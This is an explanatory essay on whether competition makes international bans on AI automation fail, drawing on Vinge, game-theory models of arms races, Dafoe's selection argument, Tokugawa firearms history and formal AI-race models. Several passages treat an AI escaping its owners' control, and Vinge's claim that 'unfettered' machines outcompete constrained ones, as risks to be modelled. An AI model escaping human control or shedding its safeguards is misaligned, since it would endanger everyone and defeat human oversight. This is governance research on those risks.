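# Whether competitive pressure makes international bans on military or economic AI automation ineffective

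## Vinge's claim and what it means for a ban to fail

In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in Ohio that technology would probably produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Vinge's reason was that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that prohibiting such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

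Vinge published that sentence in two wordings. In the symposium volume, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), he dismisses the idea of "passing laws, or having customs, that forbid such things". He then revised the paper for a magazine, the *Whole Earth Review*, and in that version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he shortened the phrase to "forbidding such things". The longer wording is more informative because it mentions customs, which include taboos and professional norms, as well as laws. Neither wording mentions a treaty. Vinge seems to have been content with the shorter one. A 2013 anthology reprinted the magazine text, *Technological Singularity* (2013), with notes he had written in 2003, in which he comments on the paragraph just before the sentence but not on the sentence itself.

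### Three claims in one passage

The passage is only a few lines long, but it contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

Vinge claims that "every advance" in automation gives a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Military automation means handing military tasks to machines, including choosing and attacking targets. Economic automation means handing paid work to machines, including research. Read literally, "every advance" is too strong, since a single advance that gave no advantage would refute it. A strong tendency would still be enough to support his conclusion about bans. Vinge doesn't argue for this tendency, though the argument that competition selects for automation is one attempt to explain it. Military and economic advantages may also differ in how much time they leave the loser to respond. A country whose factories fall behind loses customers over years and has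 time to change its mind, but a country whose army falls behind may not.

Vinge also wrote that progress toward the goal would continue even if all the governments of the world understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". This is the only part of the passage that concerns a worldwide ban.

The last claim is about displacement, in which a ban on one party lets another get the technology first. Displacement requires a "someone else", a capable party that the ban does not bind. The claim therefore describes a unilateral ban, which one state adopts, or a partial ban, which several states adopt while others stay out. If every capable party is bound and complies, the ban causes no displacement.

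Vinge argues that the world cannot forbid automation because a country that forbids it will lose the lead. That conclusion follows only if some government would refuse to join a worldwide ban, or would join and cheat, or if some private group would evade all the governments. Any of these may be true, but Vinge does not specify in the 1993 text which he had in mind.

Vinge came closer to saying it twelve years later, in his conference notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He wrote that there are "very good arguments" that banning forms of research is futile, though he did not list them. He added that nobody can ban secret military research into intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds, and he recommended encouraging public research instead. Secrecy is a better reason than displacement to expect persistence, because it would apply even to a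 ban that every government had signed. It can also be tested, because it depends on how well outsiders can detect the forbidden work.

The claim that "progress would continue" would also be true if a ban slowed progress to a tenth of its speed. A ban that delays a technology by twenty years fails if the aim was that the technology should never exist, but largely succeeds if the aim was to gain those years to prepare. Vinge himself compared the Singularity to an avalanche that people set off, and thought that they had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" even if they could not stop it.

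### Displacement and stimulation

People who quote the claim sometimes take it to mean that a ban makes rivals try harder, which is stronger than its wording supports. To see how that effect, stimulation, differs from displacement, suppose that country A would finish some machine in year 5 and country B in year 8, and that A then bans it.

| | A finishes | B finishes | World first has the machine |
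| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | year 5 | year 8 | year 5 |
| A bans it, displacement only | never | year 8 | year 8 |
| A bans it, with stimulation | never | year 6 | year 6 |

With displacement alone, B continues at its own pace and finishes first because A has stopped, but development is delayed by three years. With stimulation, B sees an opportunity or a threat and spends more than it otherwise would have, which removes most of the delay. In an extreme case, the ban might speed up the development it prohibits, with B finishing before year 5.

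Vinge asserts displacement, since "someone else will get them first" is about who gets the technology and not how hard they work to get it. Evidence for displacement would be a rival that already had a programme and completed it. Stimulation is much harder to establish because one must know what the rival would have done without the ban, and a rival that speeds up after a ban may have planned to speed up anyway. A ban in A may even slow B down if B was mostly copying A's published results.

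### Three ways for a ban to fail

A ban forbids developing, holding or using a technology, and it is international when several states bind themselves to it. An international ban on weapons is a form of arms control, which is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. Arms control also includes milder measures, such as limits on the number of weapons or rules of conduct in war. Competition can make an international ban fail at three points.

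*States never agree on a ban.* Each prefers to keep the option open, and the talks end without an agreement or with one that forbids only what no state was planning to do. This outcome is more likely for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because a government may fear that giving up the weapon also means giving up an industry. However, failed talks are weak evidence about the effect of competition, because talks also fail over money, prestige and unrelated disputes.

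*States agree to a ban, and then some of them break or abandon it.* The danger is breakout, a secret or sudden advance by one party beyond what the agreement allows. The usual remedy is verification, in which the parties check on one another using tools such as inspectors, satellites and declared inventories. Verification rarely has to be perfect, as long as it catches a violation early enough for the other parties to respond.

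*States keep the ban, and competition moves to something it does not cover.* A treaty might ban weapons that fire without a human order. Every party could comply and still build a machine that finds the target, aims, and gives a soldier four seconds to press a button. The treaty would succeed if its purpose was only to have a human press the button, but it would mostly fail if its purpose was to keep human judgement behind each attack. Compliance records would not show that failure.

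Vinge's sentence fits the first two cases well enough, since the "someone else" is a state that stays out or one that cheats. It fits the treaty with the button poorly, because all the states get the closest legal alternative at about the same time and none gets the forbidden thing first. A defender of the claim could still argue, with some justification, that competition won, but Vinge predicted something different.

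### Which game the claim needs

Whether a state will restrain itself depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Two small games from game theory appear often in the arms control literature as models of this choice. In both, states A and B each choose between restraint and automation. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

The prisoner's dilemma grew out of an experiment in early 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

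| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by automating and 2 by restraining. If B automates, A gets 1 by automating and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get 1, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both restrained. This is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels the four payoffs T, R, P and S, which here are 4, 2, 1 and 0. Only their order matters in a single round.

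The trust dilemma, better known as the stag hunt, uses the same four numbers. In the version in *The Stag Hunt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare alone.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B automates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A automates | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that the 4 and the 2 have swapped places, so leading alone is now worth less than mutual restraint. This table has two equilibria, one where both states show restraint and one where both automate. In either case, neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

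A state's beliefs about its rival therefore affect its best choice in the trust dilemma, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. In the trust dilemma, A's expected payoff is 4*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from automation, so restraint is better when *q* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's expected payoff is 2*q* from restraint and 4*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, from automation, so automation is better for every *q*, even when A is certain that B will restrain.

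A ban causes displacement only if at least one capable rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Vinge's phrase "merely assures" means that B goes ahead even though A has stopped, and B does so only if it values leading alone more than mutual restraint. If B has trust-dilemma payoffs and believes A's ban is real, its best response is to adopt a ban too.

This is a problem for Vinge's line about deadly fear. A government that fears the technology no matter who builds it will not prefer building it alone to nobody building it. If all governments feel this way, they are in a trust dilemma, where a universal ban can hold once each is sufficiently sure that the others will comply. For progress to continue, they must distrust one another or fear losing the race more than they fear the technology. Vinge's later writing suggests the second. In replies to critics that the economist Robin Hanson gathered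 in the late 1990s, Vinge imagined two states with military programmes for superhuman intelligence. Both are convinced that whoever gets there first will win, and both take increasing risks as the race nears its final hours. He thought that this "might be a real extinction event". The two governments believe they face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but they may be badly mistaken, and changing that belief could change what they choose to do.

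An observer may be unable to tell the two games apart, because states that race to win and states that race out of mutual distrust both end up in the cell with 1 and 1. An arms race alone is therefore poor evidence for Vinge's claim. It would support the claim if the states kept racing after each had good reason to believe that the other would stop.

The prisoner's dilemma does not make a ban hopeless either, since an agreement can change the payoffs. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, listed conditions that make states more likely to cooperate even in this game: little to gain by exploiting the other side, little to lose by being exploited, large gains from mutual cooperation, high costs if neither cooperates, and an expectation that the other will cooperate. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stressed the ability to tell cooperation from defection,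 which verification provides. Suppose B detects cheating with probability *p* and responds in time by automating too, so that both get 1. Cheating now brings A an average of 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than the 2 from mutual restraint once *p* exceeds two thirds. Defending the persistence claim in this setting requires arguing that the probability of detection stays below that threshold, or that detection comes too late for B to catch up.

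The tables leave out a good deal. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and calls for better models of how agreements can be enforced without a world government. Both tables also have only two players, while Vinge's "someone else" could be any of several parties. If ten parties could build a technology and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is about 35 percent.

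## The argument that competition selects for automation

Vinge did not explain why whole societies would keep yielding to the advantage of automation. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation he called military-economic adaptationism. If he is right, a country that bans a powerful technology can keep its ban only until a stronger rival takes an interest in that country.

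### Dafoe's mechanism

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology shapes society and follows a course that nobody chooses. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in a February 2025 interview that when he began his doctorate at Cornell, his department treated determinism as a straw man. Historians and sociologists of technology had studied closely how people designed bicycles and aeroplanes, and had found competing visions, dead ends and decisions that could have gone the other way. Dafoe wanted to explain patterns that appear over centuries, such as faster transport and rising energy use. Some of these trends continued even though people resisted them.

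In Dafoe's account, technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". When a technology appears, groups do different things with it, and many ignore it. Then one group becomes richer or stronger by using it in a particular way. Its neighbours can either copy the practice or lose resources to that group, through conquest or slow decline. The practice spreads in both cases.

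Nothing in this process favours practices that make people better off. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, after which the typical person's health and welfare probably fell for a very long time. Selection can explain why farming spread anyway. Land fed more people when it was farmed than when it was used for hunting, so farmers came to outnumber neighbouring foragers.

The process doesn't require constant war. Dafoe borrows the idea of "vicarious selection" from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of repeatedly crashing aeroplanes. Governments can likewise imagine losing a war for lack of a weapon and buy it beforehand. This makes the theory more plausible for peaceful periods, but also harder to test. A government that arms because it correctly foresees defeat looks much like one that arms because its generals admire new weapons,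 and Dafoe concedes that a critic could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of military greatness.

The theory works best over long periods and large areas. Dafoe compares historians who doubt it to scientists who can explain ripples by wind and thrown stones, but would be wrong to conclude that the moon has no effect on the tide. Historians who study a single decision are right that people could have chosen differently, but competition may still limit which choices survive for centuries.

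How hard groups compete also matters. Britain long kept small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its ideas about democracy, and switched to a national grid only when they became too expensive. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should leave countries more room for such preferences. He adds that warnings about falling behind an adversary are still politically persuasive in almost any country.

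Some systematic evidence links rivalry to adoption. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. Most states rely on technology invented elsewhere, so this is the copying step in Dafoe's account. The result suggests that easing a rivalry would slow adoption, but it does not show whether states would keep a ban they had agreed to.

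### Superintelligence and full automation

Dafoe describes a process that usually takes generations, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to take a few years. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race to build it.

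Aschenbrenner expected AI that can do complex knowledge work at human level as soon as 2027, Lawfare reported. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this AI would greatly accelerate AI research and lead to superintelligence about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up every branch of science and technology and give the country that had it a decisive military lead, which Aschenbrenner illustrates with the Gulf War. He thinks China can still compete, so he wants the United States to stay well ahead, which he also considers decisive for safety.

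If a lead of about a year is decisive, the losing state has no chance to copy the winner later. The pressure on governments must then come entirely from their expectations, which may be wrong. Like Vinge's argument, this one is about a country that holds back alone. It counts against a ban that binds both countries only if China would cheat and the United States would fail to notice in time.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do whole jobs, make a broader claim in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that barriers, including bans, can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

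Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. These cases are good evidence that stopping a single inventor achieves little, but weaker evidence about bans, because nobody had forbidden the telephone or the smelting of aluminium. Competition between the Aztecs and the Spanish can't explain their resemblance, since they had never met, and it more likely arose because some problems have only a few good solutions.

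Their examples of failed restrictions are more relevant. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but still failed to contain Protestantism. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Both restrictions bound only some of the people who could use the technology, so they illustrate displacement and provide little evidence about a ban that covers everyone. The monarchies also wanted to control what printers printed rather than do without printing.

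Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can replace it at nearly the same price, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. They accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to yield a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. That reply is fair, but it narrows their claim to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Testing the narrower claim requires judging the size of the advantage before knowing whether the ban held, because otherwise any lasting ban could be taken as proof that the technology offered little advantage.

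They expect the advantage from AI to be quick and overwhelming, so that any country that declines it falls far behind. They also think this advantage will defeat the compromise of letting AI assist workers but not replace them. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. If they are right, a law requiring a human in every room would become more expensive to obey as the robots became cheaper.

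Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, replied that people can still practise differential technology development, bringing some technologies forward so that they arrive before others. Dafoe considers this idea very important but has doubts about how often it can work, since somebody has to find two workable paths and predict where each leads. A person can reject the claim that all choice is an illusion and still expect most bans to fail.

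Both forecasts come from people with a financial interest in them. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund based on his thesis, and the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

Vinge had already applied similar reasoning to safeguards. He thought that any rules built into a superhuman machine, if strict enough to be effective, would make it clearly less able than "the unfettered versions". Human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. For arms control, this extends the argument from bans to milder measures, such as a treaty that permits a machine but limits its behaviour.

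The strength of this effect depends on how much the rules reduce performance. A rule that makes a machine 2 percent slower might easily survive competition if buyers also want a machine that does what they ask, and an army would prefer weapons that won't fire on its own troops. Vinge assumed, without giving evidence, that effective rules must reduce performance significantly.

### Rivals, advantage and time

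A country or company can lose out to competitors by holding back from automation only if some rival is close enough to exploit its restraint. The advantage from automating must also be large enough to outweigh the other factors that decide wars and markets, such as geography, allies and money. Unless that advantage comes as suddenly as Aschenbrenner expects, it also needs time to build up.

Suppose that two countries start with economies of equal size and one of them bans some form of automation. If the country with the ban grows at 2 percent a year and its rival at 3 percent, the rival's economy will be twice as large after about 71 years. If automation raises the rival's growth to 10 percent, this will take about nine years. With the slower growth, several generations of politicians could keep the ban, review it or negotiate with the rival before the gap became dangerous, but with the faster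 growth, the gap might become dangerous while the government that passed the ban was still in office.

AI's military effects may also arrive slowly. In *Engines of Power*, Dafoe and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, affect military power broadly but after a delay. If AI follows that pattern, a state that held back would have more time to notice and respond than it would with a single new weapon.

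The consequences of holding back may also be mild. Vinge remarked that much of the deadliness people see in competition may be unnecessary today, because "losers take on the winners' tricks" and join the winners' enterprises. If a ban fails, a country that can catch up by copying will survive, though it may have some years of lower income or weaker influence. Trying a temporary ban on technologies of this kind therefore risks fairly little. The delay would also give people time to set the initial conditions that Vinge thought they could still choose.

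An argument from selection can show where the pressure on a ban will come from and which states will feel it most, but not how long the ban will last. The prediction that every useful technology will eventually spread is consistent with a ban that collapses in five years and with one that lasts two centuries. The argument also assumes that at least one group adopts the technology, because until then the others have nothing to copy or fear. An international ban is meant to prevent that first adoption, and the argument doesn't show whether it can.

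Hindsight can make the theory look stronger than it is. People remember the inventions that transformed war and tend to forget those that armies ignored for decades without much harm. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into deterministic explanations without stating them openly.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe chose Japan as his test case because its rulers seemed to have deliberately given up a military advantage. Japanese armies had used firearms in large numbers during the sixteenth-century civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan as military leaders from 1603 to 1867, then put gun-making under central control. According to Dafoe, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had "lost the technology".

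In 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships to open Japan to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and promised to return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, after which Japan sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it was "time limited" by how long the Western powers left them alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that only an island could have held out for so long.

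The best-known version of the story about guns, Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), is more hopeful. Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for more than two hundred years after 1637, and he took this as evidence that a society can abandon a weapon. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the book that year, called it history's only case of successfully turning back the clock. Dafoe uses much the same events as evidence that a society can't abandon a weapon forever.

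Historians of Japan reject the premise. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their findings, including several counts of villagers' guns. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

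The sword hunt edict of 1588, which people often cite as the start of Japanese disarmament, ordered villagers to give up firearms along with their other weapons. Enomoto explains that in practice, officials were mostly concerned with who could wear swords in public, because swords marked a man as a warrior. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people saw village guns as farm tools for killing or scaring the animals that damaged crops.

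Guns did lose their importance in war. Production at the main gunsmithing centres fell steeply in the late seventeenth century, and flintlocks, known in Japan from the 1640s, never replaced the older matchlocks. The historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, whom the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, both say the reason was that the wars had ended. Lorge writes that peace had "rendered irrelevant" the gunpowder revolution. The same blogger, who admits to being no expert, objects in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)* that Perrin could be wrong about the causes and still right that Japan abandoned firearms. The objection has some merit for warfare, but the village counts rule out Perrin's claim that the country was almost free of guns.

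With this correction, neither side can use Japan as an example of a ban. Perrin is wrong that Japan gave up guns, and Dafoe is wrong that it lost the technology. The historians' explanation still fits Dafoe's mechanism fairly well, though, because it is also about competition. Once one family had defeated its rivals at home and the sea kept foreign ones away, nobody gained much by improving guns, so they didn't change. When Perry's steamships made the sea a much weaker barrier, Japan copied the West and kept its independence.

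The Tokugawa did restrict how people used their weapons. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to fight over land or water with bows, spears or firearms, and set death as the penalty for everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto describes villages that owned hundreds of weapons but held back for fear of the government's response. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other during protests. The lords largely kept to it because they could lose their legitimacy by breaking it. Armed rivals can therefore leave a useful weapon unused for generations, but these villages were under a government that could punish them. States that sign a treaty have no such government above them, so each has to decide for itself whether keeping the agreement is worthwhile.

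## Single-decision game models: when restraint is a state's best choice

Jervis examined why states often fail to restrain themselves even when mutual restraint would benefit them all. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

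Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it did so alone. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still better than leaving Russia with the only line. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentions the case in which neither side builds.

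He thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and then respond. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The two camps could have agreed on every other payoff and still disagreed about the bomb, because they differed so much on how bad it would be if only the Soviet Union built it.

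Technology affects those numbers. Jervis expected the most danger where attack is easier than defence and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. A state that only wants to keep what it has must then buy the same arms as an aggressor, and may have reason to strike first. He expected the least danger where defence is easier and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones.

Making mutual defection worse for both sides usually encourages restraint, but not always. If mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for each side, the game turns into Chicken, where a state that expects its rival to defect does best to back down. Each side then has a reason to convince the other that it will defect no matter what.

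### Races that cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

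Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, for a loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

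With μ and enmity *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams but leaves five with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

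Two hostile teams would each get an average payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions, but they get 0.25 in equilibrium, so their situation is much like a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends partly on the model's assumption that, at full enmity, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster that hits everyone. A government that would much rather lose a race than lose control of its technology faces a different choice, and the later models allow for this preference.

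### A danger that both sides share

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, developed at the American research organisation RAND, that treats the shared danger as a separate loss. Two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and spend less on reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting it later.

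If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but also lowers it by the danger, *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If *A* is 10, *B* is 5 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 5, or 1, so the game becomes a trust dilemma when *c* exceeds 1. Above that point, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/*c*. This threshold falls from 50 percent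 when *c* is 2 to 10 percent when *c* is 10.

If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it expects to lose *c* whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its choice. In the example, it gets 7.5 − *c* if it also accelerates and 6.5 − *c* if it holds back. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large the danger is. This is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for the United States and China to show each other that they are holding back.

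In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that *c* must be large if the usual case for racing is correct. They accept Aschenbrenner's premise that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and assume that states understand this and care most about their own survival. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people controlling it could overthrow their own democracy. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

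They concede that a state might still build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, an agreement that reduced the risk of China building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

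Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to contain an error, because as printed a state would do better to hold back even if its rival races. Swapping the two payoffs for the case where only one state races makes the table match their text. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which supports their claim that verification need not be perfect. But this depends on states caring mainly about survival. A government that wanted to dominate others would value racing alone more highly and might face a prisoner's dilemma.

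*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes one payoff at a time. The table shows one state's payoffs.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
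| After counting gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the risks lowers the payoff from a mutual race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone still has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The game changes only when the payoff from racing alone is reduced. It could be lower because decisive advantage may require a long lead, which a rival could prevent by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. With this reduction, racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same, and any added gain from cooperation, however small, makes the game a trust dilemma.

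Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have a stronger argument if, like Abraham and colleagues, they also counted the risk that a state racing alone loses control of what it builds, with catastrophic results. They take no position on whether a state should race when its rival is certain to. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

### Four outcomes in one model

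The models so far treat both states as equally, or nearly equally, capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead and the catastrophe to be any size. In its model, each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and five quantities determine the result.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Δ | Capability gap: the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth, with 0 meaning parity |
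| *W* | Winner's advantage: a state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does |
| *C* | Cost to both states if the winner loses control |
| σ | Uncertainty: how far the winner depends on luck instead of capability |
| *s* | Safety level: 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for a state that races |

A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add to 1, so one of them always builds it.

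If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(*y*) means 2.718 to the power *y*. Racing while the rival pauses improves a state's chances as much as an extra 1 − *s*, or 0.15, of capability would.

In its appendix, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* derives four thresholds for *C*, two for each state. They reduce to two formulas if *p* stands for the state's own chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *b* stands for (1 − *s*)/σ.

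- If its rival pauses, a state also pauses when *C* ≥ *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*b*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.
- If its rival races, a state still pauses when *C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *p*)(exp(*b*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The formula for a pausing rival can be rewritten as (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*b*)). A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of getting −*C* instead of 1, so racing reduces the value of victory by the amount on the left. The right-hand side is what the state gains from winning more often. This gain is smaller for a state that would probably win anyway, so leaders have less reason to race than laggards.

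Take *W* = 1, so that losing is worth nothing, with *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. This makes *b* equal to 1.5.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either state at parity | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | any *C* | *C* above 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | *C* above 3.56 | *C* above 16.38 |

At parity, both states race when *C* is below about 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. When *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these values, racing together and pausing together are both stable, which they call Trust. The table below shows the payoffs for *C* = 5, with A's first in each cell.

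| Parity, *C* = 5 | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| A races | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

State A should pause here if it is at least 20 percent sure that B will. With *C* = 2, it would need to be at least 79 percent sure. The Trust range therefore includes some cases where a vague assurance would be enough and others that would require good verification.

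With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused. Both race when *C* is below about 1.4. Above about 3.6, pausing together is the only stable outcome, because the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

Subversion is the closest any of these models comes to Vinge's case, in which a ban hands the technology to someone else. Suppose *C* is 2. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader knows this and still pauses, because its expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races. The laggard would race whatever the leader did, so the leader's pause causes displacement but not stimulation. The pause still reduces the chance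 of catastrophe to about 6 percent, from the 15 percent it would be if both raced.

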